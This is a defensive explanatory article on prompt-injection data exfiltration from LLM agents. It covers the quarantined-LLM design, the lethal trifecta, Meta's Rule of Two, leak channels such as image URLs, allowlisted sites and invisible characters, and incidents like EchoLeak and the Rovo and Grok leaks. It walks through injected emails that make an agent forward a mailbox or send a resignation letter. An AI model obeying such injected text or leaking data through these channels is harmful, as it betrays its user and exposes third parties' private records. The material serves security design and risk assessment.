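# When to use a quarantined LLM design: data exfiltration as the deciding risk

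## Prompt injection, data theft and the quarantined LLM

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared file, to make the model act against the wishes of its user or operator. One possible result is data exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. For example, if an assistant can search a mailbox and send messages, injected instructions can make it send the mailbox's contents to a stranger.

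A design available since 2023 removes much of this danger by splitting the assistant in two. The model that reads untrusted text, called the quarantined LLM, cannot take any actions. The split costs money, takes time and reduces functionality, so anyone who builds or approves such a system has to decide when the risk of data exfiltration justifies these drawbacks.

### Agents and tools

An LLM by itself only produces text. It can act when a developer connects it to tools, which are ordinary functions that search an inbox, fetch a web page, send a message or add a calendar entry. The developer lists the tools in the prompt (the text that goes into the model) and specifies what the model should write to request one, such as a line with the tool's name and some search terms. A program around the model scans each output for these requests, runs the matching function and adds the result to the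 next prompt. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defined an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop stops when the model writes a final answer instead of another request.

The model can only request tool calls. Costa, Köpf and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that the surrounding application decides whether to carry out each request, and every strict defence uses that fact. The weakness is in the input, because at each turn the application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and all the tool results so far into a single string. If a tool fetches a stranger's email, that email ends up in the same string as the user's request.

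### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that it can never interpret the input as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that LLMs may never have such a fix, because a model receives commands and data as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. He called the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term "confused deputy", which means a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its authority.

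Developers tag the parts of the input string to mark which text comes from the system's developer, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and they train the model to give each its proper weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal activity preserves these distinctions. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained simple classifiers to tell the tags apart from that activity. Because the text was the same under every tag, the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect on the activity.

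They then ran the classifiers on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when every word was tagged as the user's, so the style determined the result and the tags made almost no difference. Text that sounded like a user's request also registered mostly as the user's when it was placed inside a tool's output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion about the source of text was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

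The gardening test used gpt-oss-20b, a model from 2025, and labs have trained many models since, but prompt injection remains a problem. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### One email from start to finish

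Suppose an accountant asks her AI assistant to summarise her unread mail, which includes a message from a stranger. Most of the message is an ordinary enquiry, but in one paragraph the stranger instructs any AI system reading it to forward the mailbox to an outside address. The accountant might not notice the paragraph even if she opened the message, since an attacker can write it in white text on a white background.

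The assistant's model requests the unread messages. The application fetches five, including the stranger's, and adds them all to the prompt. The model should then summarize them, but instead it outputs a well-formed request to run the forwarding tool with the stranger's address. The application has permission to forward mail, so it runs the tool. Nobody has broken into the system, and every component has worked as its developer intended. The model then summarizes the other four messages for the accountant, who reads the summary and notices nothing wrong.

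OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes much the same scenario as a hypothetical risk for the company's browser agent, with tax documents as the stolen data. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda has since found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as the people who use them. This is evidence that attackers are trying, but not yet that they have stolen any mailboxes.

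An outward channel is any action or output through which data can reach an outsider, and the forwarding tool is only one example. Willison (2026) described a Microsoft agent whose messages could include images hosted on external websites. When someone opened such a message, their software requested the image from the website, and that request could carry private data, including links that let an outsider download the user's files.

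### Harms other than theft

Attackers can also use prompt injection for purposes other than stealing data. In one of OpenAI's tests, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter and never wrote the reply. OpenAI also lists sending money and deleting files among the possible outcomes. In David C's example, a job applicant hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. No data leaves, and the only damage is a wrong answer.

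In describing its own defences, Microsoft (2025) treats data exfiltration separately from unintended actions because the possible actions depend on the application, while exfiltration threatens nearly every kind of application. For example, an assistant that only displays text cannot buy anything, but it may still leak data if the display loads images from the web.

The remedies also differ, which matters more when choosing a design. A spending limit caps the damage from a rogue purchase but doesn't prevent email theft. Taking away the screening model's tools protects the other applicants' files, but the dishonest CV can mislead the model as easily as before. A quarantined LLM will therefore do little for someone whose main worry is wrong answers.

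Private data can also leak without an attacker, as when a user types confidential material into a model and it later appears in someone else's conversation. OWASP's 2026 ranking lists such sensitive information disclosure as a separate risk, second after prompt injection, as Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Keeping untrusted text away from a planner does not address this risk.

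### Willison's proposal of April 2023

The dual-LLM design comes from Willison's (2023) blog post, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Willison wanted an assistant with access to his private data and had concluded that the obvious fixes, such as sterner instructions or a second AI to spot attacks, did not work. The safe rule seemed to be that a model reading untrusted content (anything an attacker could have written or altered) must have no way to take a harmful action or send data out. That rule would prevent a whole assistant from doing most of what people want it to do, so he split the assistant into two models and applied the rule to only one of them.

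In Willison's scheme, one model, the planner or "Privileged LLM", takes the user's request and chooses the tool calls. The quarantined LLM reads untrusted content and has no tools. It may go wrong at any moment, so the system does not depend on it behaving correctly. Ordinary software between the two models runs the tools, stores the results and passes values around. Willison called this software the "Controller", and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls it the orchestrator. The planner sees only the names of the stored values, not their contents. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined LLM only has to pick from a fixed list of categories, the software can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the planner.

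When the accountant's five messages arrive again, the planner requests the unread mail. The orchestrator fetches it, stores it under a name such as $VAR1, and gives the planner only the name. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1, and the orchestrator passes the actual text to the quarantined LLM. The stranger's paragraph may succeed completely there, and the quarantined LLM might write a perfect request to forward the mailbox. But the orchestrator takes no tool requests from that model, so it stores the output as text under the name $VAR2. The planner, which has received none of this text, asks the orchestrator to display $VAR2. The accountant sees a strange summary, but her mailbox is not forwarded.

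The stranger can still influence the summary she reads. It could omit or misreport a message, or lead her to paste private text into a website, a danger Willison raised. If her screen renders links and images from $VAR2, they could leak the contents of the other four messages, so the orchestrator has to control links and images too. If she had asked to send the summary to a colleague, the planner would have set the colleague's address before any model read the stranger's email. The stranger could then corrupt the body of the message but not choose who receives it.

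Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes software harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner defeats its purpose. In April 2025 he added a note that Google DeepMind researchers had found a flaw in the proposal and published a more developed system, CaMeL, to address it.

### From loose to strict

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails even when the model misbehaves. The dual-LLM design is closer to the deterministic end of this range.

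Training the model is the least restrictive option. OpenAI built an automated LLM attacker to search for injections that fool its browser agent, and trains the agent to ignore them. With this kind of training, the accountant's assistant would keep all its functions and would more often disregard the stranger's paragraph. How much more often has to be measured, and OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. Spotlighting, a related defence from Microsoft, marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can better recognise it as data.

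Filters add a second model or classifier that blocks incoming email if it looks like an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker must then deceive both the filter and the assistant. This is harder but far from impossible. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

If the system had required human approval, the forwarding request would have stopped at a dialog box. Microsoft relies on this in Outlook, where Copilot drafts an email and the user has to send it. Software enforces the pause, so a prompt injection can't bypass it, but the person deciding may be tired or busy. Willison expected users to learn to click "OK" as fast as they could.

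Removing outward channels doesn't make the model less vulnerable to prompt injection, but it does prevent data from leaving through those channels. If the accountant only wants summaries, her assistant needs no forwarding tool, and the developer can stop the display from loading outside images. Microsoft blocked outside images after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through them. Data can still leak through any channel the developer overlooks.

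Dual-LLM designs go further and restrict what untrusted text can influence. Information-flow control tracks data more strictly. Software labels every piece of data by secrecy and trustworthiness, keeps the labels attached as the data moves, and checks them before each action. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, treats a planner that has read the stranger's email as working from untrusted data, and its policy then refuses any request to email an outside address. FIDES also uses a quarantined LLM, so it combines the two approaches. Both are forms of strict isolation, in which software outside the model enforces what untrusted content can influence and where private data can go, while the defences from training to approval are looser.

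Specialists disagree about how far along this range an application has to go. OpenAI ships a browser agent protected by training, monitoring and confirmation requests, and advises users to limit which accounts it can access. Costa and colleagues argue that critical applications in business, banking and medicine need deterministic guarantees. Six cyber security agencies from five countries, writing in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice rules out the accountant's assistant whatever its design. David C similarly says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for an LLM.

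Counting past incidents does not settle the disagreement. Practitioners put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's list in August 2026, for the third year running, yet Coker reports that on recorded incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. OWASP attributes the gap to security teams fighting injection so hard that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried so far. Under either explanation, an accountant's software supplier cannot assume that next year will bring few attacks. OWASP advises assuming that injected instructions will eventually get through, and restricting what the model may do and where its output may go. How much restriction an application needs depends first on whether it combines private data, untrusted content and an outward channel, as the accountant's mailbox does.

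## Finding every route by which data could leave

The accountant's mailbox is easy to judge, but in most applications the relevant facts are scattered across account permissions, add-ons and the code that displays answers. The procedure for finding them is to write three lists before discussing any defence: the private data the system can read, the untrusted content it can encounter, and every channel through which data could leave. The lists should cover everything the system can do, including things its users never ask for, because an attacker who takes over the model can make it request any tool the application offers.

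### Writing the lists

Everything the assistant's account can open belongs on the list of private data, whether or not its daily work requires it. Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian, works across Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. A list of only tasks and documents would be incomplete, because Rovo also connects to Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*. A prompt asking what Rovo could read produced a list that included databases, uploaded files and archives.

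People also tend to overlook private data in the conversation itself. A user who asks for help with a dismissal or an illness has shared private data, even if the assistant can't access any files. Anything the assistant has saved from earlier chats is also private data, as are passwords and access keys that someone once pasted into a document.

Who could have written a text is a better guide to whether it is untrusted than where it is stored. A support ticket sits in the company's own database, but a customer wrote it. Even a plain text file can carry injected instructions, and Microsoft lists web pages, emails, shared documents and tool call results as other possible carriers, along with images, audio and video for models that accept them.

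Even a reputable supplier's software can pass instructions to an AI agent. In early December 2026 a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning errors that told AI agents to send back the computer's login name, its public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools. The company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents With Requests for Sensitive Local* (2026). The developer sent nothing, and there is no sign that any agent did, though Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data. The developer's checks suggested that the response came from Alibaba's servers, so checking the sender's identity would not have helped. Tool results therefore belong on the list even when the tool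 is genuine.

Listing the outward channels takes the most work. It means checking, for each tool and display feature, whether an outsider could see any of the text involved or could only tell that the tool had run. Read-only tools are easy to overlook because they seem only to take in data, but a tool that opens web pages sends every address it requests to whoever runs the site.

### The lethal trifecta

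*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the three conditions these lists cover: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If all three lists have entries, an attacker can steal data by prompt injection. If any list is truly empty, the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to reach the model, or no way to get the data out.

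Listing the routes by which data could leave is a good first test because it doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection. But an empty list may only mean that nobody looked hard enough, and one overlooked route is enough to make a dangerous system look safe. Finding a route shows that theft is possible, but not how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do.

A system can acquire the combination gradually, through additions that each look harmless. Willison worried mainly about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets users connect tools from different suppliers to one assistant. Someone might connect a private document store one month and a web reader the next. A single connector can also be enough. A connector for GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, could read public issue reports that anyone can file, open private code, and create pull requests (proposed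 code changes) that expose that code.

Willison listed 17 demonstrations of this kind of theft, dating from April 2023 to June 2025, against products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that let data out. A vendor can do this for everyone who uses its finished product, but such fixes are little help to people who assemble their own mix of tools, because no single vendor controls the combination.

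### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, takes in other harms as well and gives developers a rule for what to cut. Meta labels three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

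Changing state means altering something, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session (the work it does before starting again with a fresh context). An agent that needs all three should run only with human approval or some other reliable check.

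Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant has A because it searches the web, and B because it holds the customer's private details for booking. Meta limits how the assistant can act on the outside world by requiring a person to confirm every reservation or payment, and by letting it open only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it has built itself.

A research assistant has A and C. It browses freely, fills in forms and sends requests to any site, so Meta limits its access to private data. Its browser runs in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) where the user is not logged in to anything, and the assistant gets little private information beyond the user's opening request. Meta also wants the user to be told how that information might be shared.

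The third example, an internal coding agent, has B and C because it can read and change a company's live systems. Meta filters everything the agent reads by author to keep out text from strangers, and has people review anything the filter blocks by mistake.

An email assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without the real mailbox, or send a message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Limiting it to trusted senders protects less than it seems to, because someone else may control a friend's account, and friends often forward strangers' emails.

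Most of these examples restrict the third property rather than remove it. The travel assistant still makes payments and opens web pages. Counting only two properties is therefore easy, but the protection depends on whether the restriction on the third holds. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

An agent may also change from one pair to another during a session if the change is in the safe direction. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without access to internal systems, then gains that access and loses the ability to communicate. Meta calls this a one-way switch. It must be one-way because text from the web stays in the agent's context. If someone restored communication after the agent had read internal files, an instruction from a web page it read earlier could still make it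 send those files out.

A new session removes the problem only if nothing carries over from earlier ones. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), from the security blog mbgsec, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state, and expects this question to become crucial for agents that keep a lasting scratch pad. The concern is sound, because an agent that saves notes while browsing on Monday and reads them on Tuesday with the company's files open has brought the stranger's text into the session with those files. For an agent with memory, the saved notes should go on the list of untrusted content, and the three properties have to be counted across sessions.

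*New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) welcomed the rule as the best practical advice available, largely because "changing state" covers harms that the trifecta leaves out. Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, but Willison, posting as simonw in *New prompt injection papers*, soon objected that this combination can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads strangers' posts and can publish under a company's name could publish anything a stranger wanted.

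Meta partly answers this objection, because property B covers sensitive systems as well as private data. An agent that can delete a company's live database has B even if it never reads a customer record. But the publishing agent doesn't have B unless the company counts its public account as a sensitive system. The objection matters less if exfiltration is the only worry, since an agent with no private data has none to leak. Anyone who approves an application for that reason should still check what else a stranger could make it do.

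Meta also says that its rule does not protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes, excessive privileges or false statements. The rule supplements the older principle of giving software only the permissions it needs. Meta acknowledges that the rule is a poor fit for some desirable uses, such as background work, where nobody is waiting to approve the agent's actions.

### Channels that people miss

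Most of the leaks researchers have demonstrated used a less obvious route than a tool that sends email, very often a web address. An address can contain extra text, and the site's owner receives that text with every request. Anything that requests an address, or tempts a person to open one, can therefore carry data out.

Image links are the best-known route for data to leave. When an application displays a model's output, it requests any linked image automatically, which sends out whatever data the model put in the address. This includes image links in a quarantined LLM's output. A clickable link sends data only if the user clicks it. A tool for opening pages can send data without a display or a click, because the model writes the address and the application requests it.

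Images can also load outside the chat window, as they did with Copilot Cowork, the Microsoft agent mentioned earlier. Willison (2026) explains in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the agent could email the user's own inbox without approval. This channel is easy to miss because a message from an assistant to its own user seems safe.

Developers often limit outgoing traffic to a list of approved sites. Anthropic did this for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Willison reports that PromptArmor, a security firm, found a way to get files out through Anthropic's own service for developers, which was on the list. The list protects data only if an attacker cannot receive data at any approved site, which is hard to ensure for any service where strangers can open accounts.

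Search queries also send text out, to whoever runs the search service. That is usually a large company with no interest in helping an attacker, but a small third-party plug-in or the search box on an unknown website is riskier. A good guide is Microsoft's general principle that a tool can leak data whenever an attacker can observe some effect of its use.

Some channels are places that outsiders can read. Microsoft's example is an application that can write to public code repositories, where a routine-looking commit (a saved change to the code) could contain private text. Outside guests can read a calendar entry they are invited to, and everyone with access to a shared document can read its comments. Willison's *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* describes a demonstration of this kind against Atlassian's MCP server. An outsider files a support ticket containing instructions, an employee uses an AI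 feature on it, and internal data ends up in the same ticket, where the outsider can read it.

Human approval does not close a channel if the person cannot see what is leaving. Microsoft warns that attackers can write instructions in non-printing characters that the model can read but the user cannot see. The same characters could carry data out in a draft that looks ordinary to the person approving it. To prevent this, an application can strip such characters before it shows or sends a draft.

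The narrowest channels leak very little data at a time. For example, an attacker who can tell whether the assistant called a certain tool learns one bit each time, the answer to a yes-or-no question. That is too slow for copying a mailbox, but about 20 such answers are enough to convey a six-digit login code. Unless the data includes short secrets like this, the risk is usually small, and closing every such channel may not be worth the trouble.

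Finally, the list should include the supplier's own uploads, although they involve no injection. In July 2026 a security researcher found that SpaceXAI's coding tool, Grok Build, was uploading far more of its customers' code than its tasks required. The company promised to delete everything it had received, but according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), developers whose code contained passwords or keys might still have to replace them.

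### Leaks in widely used products

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The assistant could read a user's emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The attack arrived in an email from a stranger, which Copilot might retrieve later while answering an unrelated question. The user did not have to click anything. According to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the flaw, researchers at Aim Labs got past Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier. The data left through an automatically loaded image, using a Teams address that the application's own restrictions allowed.

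Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. It had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. By June, Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use. The attack got past both Microsoft's existing filter and its restriction on where images could come from.

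After the repair, Microsoft registered another critical flaw in Copilot in June 2026. According to The Next Web, it let an attacker take emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine microsoft.com link. An inventory of channels therefore goes out of date and has to be redone when the product changes.

Two security firms independently found different ways to make Rovo leak data. The Hacker News (2026) reports that PromptArmor hid instructions in a file, which a user uploaded before asking Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence as requested, added what it found to an attacker's web address, and opened that address. The user saw the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the theft. Varonis found that no file was needed, because a link to Rovo could contain a ready-made prompt that ran with the user's permissions after a single click.

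Atlassian fixed the link flaw on July 8, 2026, and paid a $6,000 reward for the report. PromptArmor had reported the file route in May, and when it published its findings on August 5, it said the route still worked. No fix had been confirmed by August 8. Neither firm reported any use of its technique against a real organisation.

Administrators can switch off Rovo's web search, but *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that PromptArmor's attack still worked because the setting left the tool for opening pages in place. Nobody else has publicly reproduced this finding, but it is a good reason to test whether a setting removes a tool or only hides one use of it before crossing web access off the inventory. Meta's travel assistant avoids this problem by refusing to open addresses it has built itself.

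Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* describes how a web page could make Grok, xAI's chatbot, leak a user's conversation. When the user asked Grok to summarise the page, Grok opened an outside address that contained the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and prompts from that conversation. This was a controlled demonstration by the security firm Adversa, and there is no evidence of a mass breach. The demonstration is also relevant to Meta's research assistant. That assistant is allowed to browse anywhere because it holds little beyond the user's request, but the request may be what the user wants to keep private.

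Adversa told xAI about the problem on June 3, 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, and the leak still worked when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) appeared on August 20. Adversa's technique could also make Google's Gemini produce text that the safety filters should have blocked. But Rony Utevsky, the researcher behind the attack, told The Register that the data theft does not work on Gemini because the environment in which it runs code cannot reach outside websites.

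One of the agent attacks from July 2026 used no hidden text. Manifold Security found that any other extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, explains that Claude's extension starts certain built-in tasks when it detects a click, and did not check whether a person had made it. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, and critical for users who let Claude act without asking, because the reading then happens silently. An attacker would still have to get the data out of the browser, but both Claude and the other extension may be able to contact outside sites. An outsider started the assistant with both the forged click and the ready-made Rovo prompt, so the second list should include every way to trigger a task, alongside the texts the model reads.

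### An inventory for an email assistant

Suppose the accountant's assistant can read her mailbox and calendar, search the web, open pages, comment on shared documents and send mail without asking her. It remembers facts between chats, and its developer has blocked images from outside sites. The completed inventory might look like this.

| List | Entry | Details for this assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Mail and attachments | Clients' tax records and bank details, going back years |
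| Private data | Password resets and login codes | Short, and enough to open other accounts |
| Private data | Calendar, contacts and shared documents | Names of clients and dates of meetings |
| Private data | Conversation and saved memory | Whatever she has told the assistant |
| Untrusted content | Incoming mail | Anyone who knows her address can write it; includes attachments and quoted text |
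| Untrusted content | Invitations and shared documents | Clients and their colleagues can edit them |
| Untrusted content | Web pages and tool results | Whoever runs the site or service controls them |
| Untrusted content | Saved memory | May preserve text from any of the sources above |
| Untrusted content | Outside triggers | Links with ready-made prompts; other browser extensions |
| Outward channel | Send, reply and forward | Open to any address, without approval |
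| Outward channel | Mail to her own inbox | Open; her mail program loads outside images |
| Outward channel | Drafts she sends herself | Open; nothing strips invisible characters |
| Outward channel | Images in answers | Closed for outside sites |
| Outward channel | Links in answers | Open if she clicks |
| Outward channel | Page-opening tool | Open to any address, including ones the model builds |
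| Outward channel | Web search | Open to the search provider |
| Outward channel | Calendar invitations | Open to outside guests |
| Outward channel | Comments in shared documents | Open to everyone with access |
| Outward channel | Supplier's logs and uploads | Unknown; ask the supplier what it keeps |

All three lists have entries, so an attacker could steal her data, and under Meta's rule the assistant should not run unsupervised. Removing its ability to send mail would close two of the ten channels. One other is already closed, so seven would still be open.

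## Judging how much harm a leak would do

The accountant's inventory shows that a thief could take her clients' records. Whether she should pay to prevent the theft depends on how much harm it would do and whether that harm could be repaired.

### Why a leak is hard to repair

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in *Data Confidentiality* (2024) that data theft can't be undone the way an alteration can. The owner of an altered file can restore an earlier version, but nobody can guarantee to recover every copy of a stolen file. After a theft, the owner can only deal with the consequences and try to prevent the next leak.

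Data theft also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice it as they would a payment missing from a bank statement. The accountant's mailbox looks the same after someone has copied it. Organisations took an average of 247 days to find and contain a breach, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). That average covers all kinds of breaches but excludes those never discovered. Meanwhile, the thief can sell the same records to any number of buyers.

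Most of the people harmed would be the accountant's clients. They did not choose the assistant, may not know it exists, and cannot switch it off. She can reasonably risk her own money to save an hour a day, but she has much less right to risk their tax records.

Many of an assistant's other mistakes are easier to fix or to catch in time than a leak. The user can delete a wrong calendar entry. She can check the payee and amount before approving a payment, and there may be only a few payments a day. Approval works less well against leaks, because she would have to check each of the hundreds of web addresses the assistant may open while researching a question.

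### Other harms that cannot be undone

Harms other than data theft can also be permanent. A bank may be unable to recover a transfer once the thief has withdrawn the money, and a deleted file with no backup is gone. Irreversibility alone does not justify a quarantined LLM, because by that standard any assistant that could pay a bill would need one.

A spending limit caps the loss from rogue payments, and backups that the assistant cannot reach cap the loss from deleted files. To cap the harm from a leak, the owner has to give the assistant less data or fewer ways to send it out, but sometimes the assistant needs both the data and those ways to send it out to do its job. The risk of data theft therefore decides the design when simple limits can contain the other harms but not the leak.

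In some systems, other harms matter more than a leak. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) gives the example of a control system that distributes electricity to a large military installation. Disclosing its sensor readings would do no harm, but false or missing readings could be disastrous. An AI agent in that control room might well need strict isolation, but the reason would be what it could do to the power supply.

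### Low, moderate and high impact

US federal agencies must use FIPS 199 for most of their unclassified information, and anyone else may borrow it. The user rates each type of information separately for loss of confidentiality, integrity (protection from improper changes) and availability. For a leak, only the confidentiality rating matters:

- **Low:** disclosure would have a limited adverse effect, such as a minor financial loss or minor harm to individuals.
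- **Moderate:** the effect would be serious, such as a significant financial loss, or significant harm to people that stops short of death or life-threatening injury.
- **High:** the effect would be severe or catastrophic. Examples are a major financial loss, an organisation's inability to perform one of its main functions, and harm that involves deaths or life-threatening injuries.

In NIST's examples, a financial organisation rates its routine administrative information low, a contracting office rates sensitive details of a planned purchase moderate, and a law enforcement agency rates its investigation files high. NIST puts no dollar amounts on "significant" or "major" and tells each organisation to judge them in its own context. A loss that is minor for a bank could close an accountant's practice.

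A system takes the highest rating of anything it holds. The accountant's mailbox would probably rate moderate, because criminals could use the tax records and bank details for fraud. But if one client is hiding from a violent former partner and her tax return shows her new address, that one document raises the whole mailbox to high. An easy improvement would be to move the return somewhere the assistant cannot read.

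NIST requires agencies to protect passwords and access keys at the level of the most sensitive user information in the same system. That may be too low for an assistant, since a reset code in a mailbox with nothing else sensitive in it can give a thief access to a bank account. The code should get the same rating as whatever it unlocks. However, credentials are the only kind of data whose leak an owner can partly reverse, by replacing them before the thief uses them.

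The harm from leaking trade secrets or legal advice is easy to underrate because the leak may not physically injure anyone. The law generally protects a trade secret only while it remains secret, so a single publication can destroy the asset. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients from compulsory disclosure. But an opponent who reads stolen legal advice may learn the client's strategy, even if a court decides that the theft did not end the privilege.

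### What the law requires after a leak

Legal duties give a second measure of severity. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to most healthcare providers and insurers and to contractors that handle patient data for them. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in *Breach Notification Rule* that an organisation must presume an improper disclosure is a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. To show this, it must consider at least what the data was, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

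Prompt injection makes that case hard to argue, since the recipient is an attacker who sought the data. Without good logs, a clinic could not show that a patient's notes had not been sent out. HIPAA also exempts data that the organisation has properly encrypted, but this will rarely help, because an assistant has to read the text unencrypted and can send it out unencrypted.

After a breach, the organisation must notify the patients without unreasonable delay and no later than 60 days after discovering it. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state, it must also notify prominent media outlets there. HHS has postponed its planned changes to HIPAA's security requirements from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026), so a clinic choosing a design now must follow the existing rules.

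The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all kinds of personal data. Article 33, in *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*, requires an organisation to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* explains that if the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. These rules give a rough scale for judging a leak, from one that needs no report, to one that must be reported to the authority, to one that the organisation must also explain to its customers.

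The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and focusing on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that final talks cannot begin until the Parliament has settled its own position.

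Neither deadline starts until someone discovers the leak, so the duties do little for victims of a theft that nobody notices. They still show how seriously legislators take a given kind of data.

### What a breach costs

The best-known figures come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), which put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, a record and 12% more than a year earlier. The research firm Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations for the report, all of which suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). The law firm Baker Donelson gives averages of $11.5 million in the United States, $6.64 million in healthcare and $6.29 million in finance. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, against $4.32 million for shorter ones.

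These numbers are rough estimates. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) says that researchers interviewed people who knew about each breach and asked them to estimate its costs on a scale. The researchers did not audit any accounts. IBM warns that the sample was not scientific, that nobody can calculate margins of error from it, and that it probably leaned towards organisations with mature security programmes.

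The 2025 study also left out very small and very large breaches, and its smallest involved 2,960 records. An accountant with 300 clients falls well below that, so the $4.99 million figure cannot be used to estimate her loss. Dividing IBM's average by the number of records would not give a reliable estimate either, because the cost of investigating a breach does not shrink in proportion to its size.

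IBM's cost headings are more useful to her than its average, because she can put her own figure against each: detecting and investigating the breach, notifying people, helping them afterwards (including legal costs and fines), and lost business. She should then add the harm to her clients, because IBM counts only what the breached organisation pays. If a thief empties a client's bank account, IBM's figures include only the part of the loss that the organisation reimburses.

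### The break-even rule

A cost estimate covers what happens if data leaks. The decision also depends on how likely that is. Suppose attackers make *a* attempts a year to steal data through an assistant, and each succeeds with probability *p*. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*a*, so the chance of at least one leak in the year is

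1 − (1 − *p*)^*a*.

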